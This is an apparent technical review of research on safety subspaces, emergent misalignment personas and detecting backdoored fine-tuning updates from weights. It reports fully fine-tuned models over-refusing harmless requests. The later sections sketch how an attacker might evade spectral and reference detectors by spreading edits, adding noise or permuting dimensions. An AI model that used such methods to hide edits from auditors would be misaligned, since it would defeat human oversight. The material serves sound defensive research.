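An update's strongest directions can carry a behavior without being specific to it. Altaf's updates for instructions, Wikipedia articles and code shared some of their top output directions, so a direction that matters for refusal may also matter for arithmetic. If refusal had directions of its own, a developer could protect them during later training, or restore them afterward, and leave everything else alone. Researchers disagree about whether such a "safety subspace" exists. (A subspace consists of all the combinations of some chosen set of directions.)

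### How to compare two updates

Projection measures how much of one update lies along the top directions of another. Let the columns of U be the top k output directions of a reference update. The part of ΔW that writes along those directions is

UUᵀΔW

and its energy, divided by the energy of ΔW, is the share kept. If the matrix has m outputs, k random directions keep k/m of the energy on average. For example, 1,024 random directions out of 4,096 keep 25%. Researchers can also run the model with only the kept part, or with only the rest, and see how its behavior changes.

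Subspace overlap compares only the strong directions of both updates. It is the sum of the squared dot products between the top j output directions of one update and the top k of the other, divided by the smaller of j and k. It is 1 if one subspace lies inside the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces, it averages the larger of j and k divided by the output dimension m. When m is 4,096, that average is 0.10 for subspaces of 100 and 400 directions, and 0.20 for 100 and 800. A raw overlap therefore means little without the random baseline for the same j, k and m.

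Two subspaces can also have a high overlap score when each contains a direction that the other lacks. For example, two subspaces of 100 directions that share 99 of them score 0.99. The score also doesn't depend on the signs of the directions, as in Altaf's comparison with the swapped-label control.

The overlap between two updates also depends on whether we compare their input or output directions. Suppose one update pushes the output along u for harmful prompts, whose inputs lie along v₁, and another pushes it along the same u for math problems, whose inputs lie along v₂. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, the output overlap is 1 but the input overlap is 0, and neither update affects the other's prompts.

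### Restoring refusals with a projected update

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that safety occupies a low-rank subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. Their method repairs a model that has lost its refusals, in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original safe model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then reverse the sign of the update. The result is a "safety vector" that should push a model toward refusing.
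2. Give the safe model 128 harmful prompts with refusals as answers, and find the main directions of each layer's outputs.
3. Project the safety vector onto those directions, enlarge the strongest ones, and add the result to the damaged model.

They tested this on models fine-tuned for news classification, question classification and medical answers, with some harmful examples mixed into the training data. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. RESTA is an earlier method that adds a safety vector without projecting it. BLEU measures how closely an answer matches a reference text.

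| Task | Task score: fine-tuned, RESTA, projected | Harmful requests refused: fine-tuned, RESTA, projected |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 86%, 69%, 85% | 4%, 51%, 100% |
| Yahoo Answers | 63%, 25%, 64% | 4%, 33%, 100% |
| Medical answers (BLEU) | 0.44, 0.18, 0.42 | 11%, 91%, 99% |

Projection restored refusals almost completely with little loss in task performance. Its advantage was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where RESTA already reached 99% refusal on AG's News with no loss of accuracy.

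In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues more directly separated the part of an update that improved refusals from the part that damaged general ability. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on one set of jailbreak prompts from 81% to 92%. The training also cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 68.3 to 20.0, and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the projected part of this update to the original model, the refusal rate was still 92%, but the model scored 68.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and 81.9 on IFEval.

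This is good evidence that the repair works, but weaker evidence that the subspace is specific to safety. A layer's output may have much the same main directions on harmful prompts as on other prompts, and Zhou and colleagues did not try harmless prompts or a random subspace of the same size. Projection also changes the size of the safety vector, so some of the advantage over RESTA could come from adding a smaller update. Their proof that the subspace excludes changes that suppress general abilities assumes that such changes have no effect on safety and therefore can't be among the main directions, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

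The term "low-rank" also overstates how few directions were kept. At a typical setting, the shares of directions kept in one layer's query and value matrices differed by more than 30 percentage points, so at least one of them kept over 30% of its directions.

### Refusal training that leaves other abilities alone

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a related case from training experiments in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They fine-tuned instruct models, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, without any general data. WildJailbreak measures how often jailbreaks succeed, so lower scores are better.

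| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

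When Mou and colleagues read the fully fine-tuned models' answers, they found that the models often refused harmless requests, which presumably explains much of the collapse in their MMLU scores. LoRA made the models safer without this side effect. The gains also accumulated over three rounds of LoRA training, each with new kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreak success rate on Llama fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point.

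Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry. For each matrix, they compared the top eight input directions of the update with the top eight of the original W and took the largest cosine. Even in the matrices where this cosine was highest, it was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, compared with over 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing abilities.

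But random directions would give almost the same result. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 64 cosines between two random sets of eight directions is about 0.04, and the largest across a couple of hundred matrices is about 0.06. LoRA's input directions may also be close to random, because they come from the randomly initialized matrix A, unless training changes A a lot. The low cosines may therefore be due more to LoRA than to safety.

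The comparison with other subjects is more informative because it holds the method fixed. LoRA updates trained on 4,000 examples of code or finance had higher cosines with W's principal directions than the safety update did, and they harmed general abilities more. This supports a real difference between safety and the other two subjects. The difference could still reflect how easy refusals are to learn, since an easier task may move the LoRA matrix A less from its random start. Measuring how far A moved would help test this explanation.

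Mou and colleagues also measured how far each update shifts the model's activations. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA shifted them less on ordinary instructions and more on jailbreaks. A developer would want this pattern from a safety update, and it fits Jain and colleagues' finding that the strongest input directions of a safety update respond mainly to unsafe prompts. Both results could occur without any output directions exclusive to safety.

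### The same directions help math and harm

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether the alignment update, the difference between a pretrained model and its released instruct version, has top directions specific to safety. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen instruct models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful questions and answers. They projected each fine-tuning update onto the alignment update's top output directions and added the result to the instruct model.

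For both useful and harmful new training, the energy kept rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions. Later training therefore neither concentrated in nor avoided the directions that alignment had used most.

Rounding might account for some of this evenness. Ponkshe and colleagues loaded the models in bf16 and used a learning rate of 0.00001. If the weights stayed in bf16 during training, rounding would erase a step of that size at any weight larger than about 0.004, and the surviving changes would be scattered through the matrix.

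The effect on behavior was uneven, even though the energy was evenly spread. The table compares keeping only the part of the new update along the top half of the alignment directions with keeping only the part along the same number of random directions. GSM8K accuracy measures the effect of the math training. For the harmful training, GPT-4o-mini rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

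| Model | GSM8K: before, after | Top half, random half | Harmfulness: before, after | Top half, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 61% | 55%, 53% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92, 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 72% | 65%, 64% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81, 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 81% | 76%, 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66, 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51, 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20%, 30% | 26%, 25% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61, 2.15 |

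In every model, useful and harmful training both had more effect along the alignment directions than along random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions, and that they amplify both kinds of training equally.

The evidence for the amplification is stronger than the evidence for the equality. With half of the directions, the alignment directions retained on average 12 percentage points more of the gain in math than random directions did, and 24 points more of the rise in harmfulness. With a quarter of the directions, the figures are 9 and 24. These directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for math. However, the math differences are only one to three percentage points of accuracy, about as large as chance could produce on GSM8K, and there is no reason to think that a step on the harmfulness scale is comparable to a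 step in accuracy.

Their removal experiment, however, suggests that the alignment directions are not specific to safety. They trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Math accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, removing them should have reduced harmfulness more than accuracy. Using this method to filter out harmful training would also remove the useful part of the update. Removing the directions from a single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't separate the harmful part from the useful part either, in any of the ten layers they tried.

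Ponkshe and colleagues also measured subspace overlap between the updates and found that all pairs overlapped more than chance. If there were a shared safety subspace, the harmful and alignment updates should overlap especially strongly, because both affect safety, though in opposite ways. But the harmful and math updates overlapped more. The comparison is biased toward this result, because the harmful and math updates started from the same instruct model, whereas the alignment update started from the pretrained one. It also lacks a ceiling, such as the overlap between two harmful updates trained on different data, so it is hard to say how much overlap a shared safety subspace should produce.

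An alignment update includes much more than safety, so they also fine-tuned pretrained models on safe answers alone and repeated the tests. The conclusions were the same, but this training had taught the models relatively little safety. Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official chat version. A subspace from such a weak update is a poor candidate for a safety subspace. They obtained similar results for a Llama 3.2 1B model trained with DPO on safety preferences.

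### Three different claims about safety

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they test different subspaces:

| Study | Source of the subspace | Side | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | layer outputs on harmful prompts | output | does adding a projected safety vector restore refusals? |
| Mou and colleagues | a refusal update | input | does it avoid the principal directions of W? |
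| Ponkshe and colleagues | an alignment or safety update | output | do other kinds of training use the same directions? |

A refusal update can avoid W's principal directions and still share output directions with a math update. A projected safety vector can also restore refusals without harming a task, even if its output directions serve many purposes, because its effect depends on which inputs it responds to and on the sign of the change. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the successful repairs, but they count against the explanation that the repairs work because safety has its own subspace.

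Ponkshe and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that Zhou and colleagues' subspace is specific to safety. They compared the main activation directions for math problems with those for harmful prompts and found that the overlap was well above chance. Two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with the math problems. A subspace built from harmful prompts may therefore consist largely of directions the model uses for all kinds of prompts.

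None of this rules out a single direction that controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find such directions in a given model's activations and use them to steer it, but reject the stronger claim that safety has a stable subspace that developers can edit without affecting anything else. On present evidence, I think they are right about output directions, but input directions remain largely untested. A good test would be to train refusal and an equally simple harmless habit, such as answering in French, from the same checkpoint, and compare the input and output directions of the two updates. Using the similarity between repeated runs of each as a ceiling, this comparison would show whether refusal is special.

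### A persona that nobody trained for

Emergent misalignment gives a different kind of test, because the training examples never show the resulting persona directly. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code containing security flaws that the answer never mentioned. The models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed a wish to destroy humanity. About 20% of GPT-4o's responses to such questions were misaligned, compared with about 5% of those from an open Qwen coding model.

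In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used the same data to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B. They computed a persona direction by taking misaligned and aligned answers from models that LoRA had made misaligned, and subtracting the average activations on the aligned answers from those on the misaligned ones. The direction has some causal effect, since adding it to the activations of a model not trained on the insecure code made about 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with 1.1% for a random direction of equal size.

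They then asked how much each weight update writes along the persona direction p, a vector of length one. Their measure, enrichment, is

d × (energy of pᵀΔW) / (energy of ΔW)

where d is the number of output dimensions, here 5,120. A random direction scores 1 on average. The table shows the scores in a group of late layers, with a control trained on secure code, and the share of answers that were misaligned after training on insecure code.

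| Training method and starting model | Enrichment, insecure code | Enrichment, secure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, pretrained | 3.15 | 1.37 | 1.84% |
| LoRA, instruct | 3.68 | 1.71 | 3.41% |
| Full fine-tuning, pretrained | 1.32 | 1.28 | 0.06% |
| Full fine-tuning, instruct | 1.43 | 1.45 | 0.34% |

Only LoRA on insecure code stands out, at 3.68 times chance, but even there the persona direction accounts for only 0.07% of the update's energy (3.68/5,120). The LoRA updates have rank 32, so their strongest direction must hold at least 1/32 of the energy. If that direction's output lay exactly along the persona direction, the enrichment would be at least 160 times chance. The persona direction is therefore far from being the update's top output direction in these layers. This contrasts with the theorem in which a persona shared by every example dominates the update. However,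 the persona in that theorem is a pattern in the gradients and need not match a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers.

The enrichment also depends on how the researchers define the persona. Drake and Eberstadt built another persona direction from the original instruct model by prompting it to act evil or ethical. Adding this direction to the activations caused misaligned answers, and in the instruct model it did so far more effectively than their first direction. They had predicted that LoRA updates would concentrate on it too, but every update scored between 1.04 and 1.49. Their first direction came from LoRA models, so it may partly reflect changes that LoRA itself makes.

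### What LoRA results leave open

Full fine-tuning barely produced the persona in the insecure-code experiment, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA puts a persona in a particular direction while full fine-tuning spreads it out. The training software alone doesn't explain the difference in behavior, since LoRA still produced 3.5% misaligned answers when Drake and Eberstadt ran it with the same software and learning rate as full fine-tuning.

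Training on bad medical advice allows a fairer comparison, with 21–22% of answers misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25–29% after LoRA. The full fine-tuning update projected only 1.1 to 1.2 times as strongly onto the persona direction as onto an unrelated sentiment direction. Drake and Eberstadt consider this check inconclusive, but it suggests that a random direction is too easy a baseline, because an update may project more strongly onto any direction the model already uses.

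They also truncated the medical update. The misalignment returned gradually as they kept more directions, approaching its full rate by 256. An update trained on good advice produced almost no misalignment at any rank they tried. A persona learned by full fine-tuning can therefore depend on many directions. As in other truncation tests, shrinking the whole update would be a useful control.

Suppressing the persona direction during training reduced misalignment in one experiment and increased it in the other. With LoRA on insecure code, removing the direction cut misaligned answers from 4.8% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4%. The model still learned to write insecure code. With full fine-tuning on medical advice, steering activations away from the persona direction specific to that training raised misalignment from 19% to 28% on average over three runs, apparently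 because training compensated for the steering. The experiments differ in data, training method and type of intervention, so they don't isolate the cause of the difference, but they do show that a model can learn a persona in other ways even when one direction matters for it.

Different kinds of bad training data also do not lead to one common persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions for insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, after rescaling the activations so that naturally large ones would not dominate. The cosine was 0.27 between code and medicine and at most 0.12 for the other pairs. Repeated runs on insecure code, a kind of baseline that the safety comparisons lack, gave 0.75 to 0.84, so the low values are not just variation between runs.

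Several of the clearest results on concentrated behaviors come only from LoRA, including AuditBench's rank-one quirks and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' experiments on personas. The same behaviors may not be as concentrated after full fine-tuning. Results also vary with LoRA settings. On Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, although higher-rank updates also learn the task faster, so rank may not be the only cause. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low rates at every rank.

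In deliberate character training, a developer would normally demonstrate a trait such as curiosity or kindness in conversations on many subjects. This pushes the model toward the trait more consistently than insecure code pushes it toward a misaligned persona, so the theory predicts a more concentrated update. The insecure-code and medical-advice experiments can't confirm that prediction.

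## Whether an edit can be detected from the weights

Where an edit sits determines what an auditor has to know to find it. If the edit is an outlier, the auditor can decompose ΔW and find the edit's direction without knowing what the developer trained. If it lies in the bulk, decomposition doesn't help, because noise produces equally strong directions. The auditor then needs a reference, such as another update that taught the same behavior.

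In the 4096 by 4096 example, with noise of 0.0001 per entry, a signal of strength 0.005 produces no outlier but is easy to detect for an auditor who already knows its directions. In practice, the auditor would instead have a reference, which is another noisy update that contains the same signal. The auditor can compare the two updates by taking their inner product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The shared signal contributes 0.005² = 0.000025, while the two sets of noise contribute a random amount of about 0.000041, so one pair of matrices isn't enough to detect the signal. Over many pairs, however, the signal's contributions add up because they always have the same sign, while the noise partly cancels. With the average of 16 reference updates and 64 matrices per model, the signal is about 20 times the noise, so references can reveal an edit that produces no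 outlier in any matrix.

Both approaches start from ΔW, so both require the base model. The exception is a LoRA adapter, a file that contains only the update.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the first approach. Their monitor, WeightWatch, rests on the idea that an update's strongest directions correspond to newly learned behaviors. It works as follows:

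1. Compute ΔW for the attention-output matrix and the feed-forward down-projection in each layer. These two matrices write directly to the activations that pass from layer to layer.
2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations.
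4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

If ordinary inputs are independent draws from one source, the latest of n inputs has a 1/n chance of being the highest on a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. The chance of a false alarm across t directions is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

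Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B, which refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The table shows how often the monitor flagged an input by the end of the model's reply.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | one word | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | three words together | 100% | 0.4% |
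| LoRA | any of three words | 67% | 0.2% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | one word | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | two words together | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two words | 93% | 0.6% |
| RL with poisoned feedback | one word or phrase | 99.8% | 0.7% |

They summarize these results as 93% to 100%, which is true of eight of the nine setups. They attribute the exception to two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so fall within the normal ranges. But when they retrained that model with rarer triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70% of triggered inputs, so common words can't be the whole explanation. The quality of the training data also matters. In an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which often wrote incoherent text, detection rates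 for the same three kinds of trigger averaged 99%, 56% and 73%.

A flag from the monitor doesn't prove that the backdoor works. In full fine-tuning, the backdoors took about 250 training steps to develop, but the monitor flagged every use of the one-word and two-word triggers after 100 steps. It evidently detects that training has made the model treat certain words specially, regardless of what the model does with them.

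The most informative direction need not be the strongest. In one of the models trained with poisoned feedback, a single direction, the twelfth strongest in its matrix, cleanly separated prompts that contained the trigger from prompts that didn't, whether or not the request was harmful. Keeping only the strongest direction, as in the AuditBench experiment, would have deleted this one. The update covered all training after pretraining, including ordinary preference training, which may account for some of the stronger directions. Zhong and Raghunathan did not calculate a noise edge, but judging by Altaf's counts for released models, the twelfth direction was probably an outlier too.

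Measuring only the size of the change works much less well. Zhong and Raghunathan flagged the prompts on which the base and fine-tuned models' activations differed most. Depending on the model, this caught 11.5% to 97% of triggered prompts at a 2% false alarm rate, because ordinary safety training also changes activations a lot.

The monitor was also tested on models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge of a topic. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful questions in a model trained to block them. For a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the rate was only 36%. The monitor falsely flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary inputs.

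### What the directions reveal in released models

The same directions can help an auditor who has no particular behavior in mind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, collected those with the most extreme similarities to each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarize them in at most ten words. Refusals appeared in about 5.5% of the summaries for Llama and Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. Emoji appeared in 26 summaries for Qwen, two for Llama and one for OLMo. Qwen also used emoji most often when tested on 50 prompts where one would be appropriate, including one in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

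All three models also had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan checked a sample. Midjourney accounted for about 0.1% of the examples and appeared in three summaries, while political topics accounted for 2% to 4% and appeared in none. If the summaries are accurate, a rare but distinctive pattern can reach the top 20 directions, which is encouraging for detecting narrow edits. But any direction, even a random one, has some conversations at its extremes, and GPT-5.1 would describe some pattern in those too. Summaries for random directions would show how many of these findings to expect by chance.

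This kind of monitor can find only behaviors that occur in the conversations it processes, so it misses a backdoor if nobody types the trigger.

Subtracting the base model also matters, because the update's strongest directions can fail to stand out in the spectrum of the finished weights W. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed W instead of the update, the monitor still flagged every triggered prompt in two of the five models trained with poisoned feedback. In another, it flagged only 7% of them, even with thresholds loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary inputs.

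### Comparing an update with known examples

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, take the second approach. Their method, TRACE, uses only the weights and never runs the audited model:

1. Fine-tune copies of the base model to produce three groups of reference updates. One group learns to comply with harmful requests, one learns to refuse them, and one learns benign chat, math and coding tasks.
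2. Average the updates in each group, then average the refusal and benign results into a single non-harmful reference, N. Call the harmful reference H.
3. Find the nonnegative numbers a and b that make aH + bN as close as possible to the update under audit.
4. Compute the score a/(a + b).

The calculation uses only inner products between whole updates. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score measures the update's position relative to the two references and does not directly estimate the harmful share of the training data.

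However, the score rises with the share of harmful examples in the training data. Bao and colleagues trained 760 LoRA updates on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, varying the harmful share from 0% to 100%. The rank correlation between share and score was 0.986 to 0.992 within each model. When they kept the share fixed and made the dataset four times larger, the score hardly changed, so it reflects the share of harmful examples and not their number.

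A higher harmful share also means more harmful prompts, which could raise the score even if the model learned to refuse them. To rule this out, Bao and colleagues trained matched pairs of updates with the same prompts, benign examples, order and random seed. Only the answers to the harmful prompts differed, with compliance in one run and refusal in the other. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update scores higher than a randomly chosen refusal update. A value of 0.5 is chance. TRACE reached 0.988 overall, compared with 0.744 for the total size of the update, 0.681 for a set of spectral statistics and 0.566 for an adapted version of WeightWatch. The results depend on how many of the prompts were harmful:

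| Share of harmful prompts | TRACE | Total size | Spectral statistics | Adapted WeightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.491 |
| 5% | 0.998 | 0.625 | 0.530 | 0.455 |
| 25% | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.670 | 0.515 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.661 |

In the last row, update size alone separates the pairs perfectly, which suggests that they differ in more than harmfulness. All the refusals came from eight fixed templates, which are probably much easier to learn than varied harmful answers, so those updates may have stopped growing sooner. The refusal references used the same templates, even in a test where the other data was new. TRACE may therefore be partly detecting those eight texts. The templates can't explain all of the results, since TRACE also separated updates with 5% harmful data from purely benign ones, with an AUROC of 0.995. Refusals written separately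 for each prompt would be a harder test.

Other checks support the method within its intended use. The score still tracked the share of harmful examples when Bao and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples from a broad instruction dataset, with at most 10% of them harmful. It also correlated with the jailbreak success rate, at 0.72 to 0.93 across the four models. Much of that correlation comes from differences between kinds of training, and it ranged from −0.18 to 0.52 after they accounted for the kind and length of training. The score is therefore a better guide to what a model learned than to exactly how harmful it became.

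TRACE works by comparison, so it also needs the right references. On backdoored models, the original version had an AUROC of 0.232, meaning it usually rated clean updates as more harmful than backdoored ones. Adding the average of 24 backdoored updates as a reference raised the AUROC to 0.721, but using only eight gave about 0.35. An auditor who suspects an unknown backdoor has no obvious way to build such a reference.

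### Why WeightWatch does poorly in the TRACE comparison

The original WeightWatch detects backdoors almost perfectly, but it does so by flagging individual inputs based on the model's activations. Bao and colleagues needed a method that classifies a whole checkpoint without running it, so the 0.566 score for their adapted version does not contradict the original result.

They also had to apply it to different matrices, because their LoRA updates changed only the query and value matrices and not the two that WeightWatch normally decomposes. The adapted version compares the input directions of the query and value updates and ignores their output directions, strengths and signs. Each update had a rank of only eight, so the limit of 20 directions did not exclude any. The baseline therefore does not test whether the strongest directions reveal the behavior.

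The matched test is particularly hard for such a measure because the two runs in each pair see identical prompts, so their input directions should be similar. The runs differ mainly in how the model responds, which affects the outputs and the signs. Altaf's overlap measure, which also ignored signs, had the same trouble with half-swapped preferences. TRACE's inner product keeps the signs, strengths and both sides of each direction.

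It would be equally wrong to conclude from TRACE's success that harmful training sits in the bulk. The inner product of two updates is the sum, over every pair of their singular directions, of

σᵢσ′ⱼ(uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(vᵢ·v′ⱼ)

where the primes mark the second update. One strong shared direction can produce the same total as thousands of weak ones. A LoRA update of rank eight has no full-size bulk in any case.

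Bao and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, where the question does make sense. The rank correlation between harmful share and score was 0.940 to 0.991 with references from full fine-tuning, and still 0.916 to 0.991 with LoRA references. The second result is surprising because the two methods' harmful directions (the harmful reference minus the non-harmful one) had cosines of only 0.003 to 0.006 in three of the four models. That is less negligible than it looks. These updates have hundreds of millions of entries, and two random updates of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.00004. A slight but consistent overlap may be all the score requires. (In the fourth model, OLMo, the cosine was 0.951, a difference that they don't explain.)

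A direct test would split each full fine-tuning update at its noise edge and compute the TRACE score from each part. If the score from the part below the edge still tracked the harmful share, that would be strong evidence of learned behavior in the bulk.

### Detectors based on spectral statistics

Simple spectral statistics did poorly in the matched test but can do very well on backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarized the update to each of four attention matrices in one layer by five numbers:

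- the strongest singular value
- the total size (Frobenius norm)
- the strongest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large

A classifier trained on 400 benign and 100 backdoored LoRA updates made no errors when tested on 50 more of each, on any of three models with two to three billion parameters. Used alone, the largest singular value and the total size of an update were weak predictors, with average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.65. Measures of an update's shape separated the two groups better, with the concentration measures reaching 0.75 to 0.83 and kurtosis 0.79 to 0.98.

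The theory helps explain this. One of the paper's backdoors makes the model output "HACKED" whenever a rare token appears, so every poisoned example pushes the output in the same direction. With 5% of the training data poisoned, a token from the "HACKED" family ranked about fifth on average among the 20 tokens most promoted by the strongest direction in one Llama matrix, but with 1% poisoned, it was usually absent from the top 20. A more varied backdoor might leave a weaker pattern. The classifier could also have picked up some difference between datasets, because the benign updates came from eight different ones and the paper doesn't specify which clean data the backdoored updates used.

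Bao and colleagues credit Paul for their spectral baseline, but it uses these same five statistics and leaves out the most important features in Paul's classifier, which compare an update's directions with those of healthy updates. These features' coefficients were on average ten times as large as those of the shape features and thirty times as large as those of the size features. The baseline's AUROC of 0.681 therefore counts against using shape and size alone, but not against Paul's full method.

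Paul's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The healthy updates came from SFT and the harmful ones from DPO, so the classifier could have been separating the training methods instead of harmful from healthy updates. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences avoids that problem, but those updates all used the same random seed, and within each group they differed mainly in the length of training. The test updates therefore closely resembled the ones used to train the classifier.

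Detectors of this kind also have to be calibrated for each model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in LoRA updates that train a model to recognize prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a model. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a measure of how much the update's size varied between matrices identified every backdoor without a false alarm. On the 7-billion-parameter version, its AUROC was only 0.65, because the random seed affected the measure more than the number of poisoned examples did. A threshold set at LoRA rank 16 also failed at other ranks, catching no backdoors at rank 8 and flagging every clean update at rank 32. A test that instead ran the model on suspicious phrases worked on the larger model without recalibration.

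### Hiding an edit by spreading it out

None of these results involves an attacker who knows the detector and tries to evade it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could spread the edit across more attention matrices or singular directions. They expect this to make the backdoor less effective but did not try it, and nobody else seems to have tested it against a spectral detector. The closest experiment is probably in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), which limits how much a backdoor changes the parameters during training, but it deals with conspicuous neurons rather than singular directions.

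A backdoor with one trigger and one response has too little variety to spread across many directions of one matrix. Spreading it across layers looks easier. A model with 32 layers has 64 matrices that write directly to the activations passed between layers. If their contributions simply added up, an edit that needs a strength of 0.05 in one matrix would need only about 0.0008 in each of the 64, far below the 0.0064 at which an outlier appears in the running example. Real layers interact in more complicated ways, so the experiment is worth running, but its result could differ from this estimate.

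An attacker could also add random noise to the weights to raise the edge of the bulk. To hide a direction of strength 0.05 in the example, the noise would have to be about eight times larger, or 0.0008 per weight, which is 4% of a typical weight of 0.02. Altaf found that random changes of around 13% ruined a small model's math performance, but it is unclear whether a model would tolerate 4%. References are harder to defeat this way because, in a single matrix, the inner product with a low-noise reference containing the same direction would still be about eight times what the added noise typically contributes.

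An attacker who knows which references a reference-based detector uses could train the update to avoid resembling them. Bao and colleagues report no test of this. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch isn't robust to deliberate evasion. For example, an attacker could reorder the model's internal dimensions, which would leave its behavior unchanged but make subtracting the base model's weights meaningless. This would be easy to notice, though, because the difference between the two models would be suspiciously large.

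*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to hide a backdoor in the random weights of a network with one hidden layer, so that no efficient test can find it even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that finding a sparse signal hidden in random data is computationally hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction also requires weights drawn from a known random distribution. Pretrained weights don't meet that condition, so the proof doesn't establish that an attacker could hide an edit this well in a language model.

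## What the location implies for robustness and the loss of safety training

Users usually modify a model after safety training by rounding its weights to save memory, pruning it, or fine-tuning it. We can use an edit's location in the spectrum to make some predictions about which of these changes it will survive, but experiments on refusal support only some of those predictions.

### How far a disturbance moves one direction

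In the 4096 by 4096 example, the update is mostly noise of 0.0001 per weight and has a total size of about 0.41. Adding a fresh random matrix N of the same total size changes the response to a unit input v, along a unit output direction u, by uᵀNv. This is a weighted sum of the entries of N, and the squared weights add up to 1, so the sum is typically as large as a single entry, or 0.0001. That is under 1% of a signal of strength 0.0128 and 2% of a signal of strength 0.005, which is too weak to produce an outlier.

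Noise of this size therefore erases neither an outlier nor a buried signal. To match the signal, the noise would have to reach 0.0128 per weight, nearly two thirds of a typical weight of 0.02, and the model would stop working long before that. Even the 13% random change that broke a model in Altaf's test would move this signal by only a fifth.

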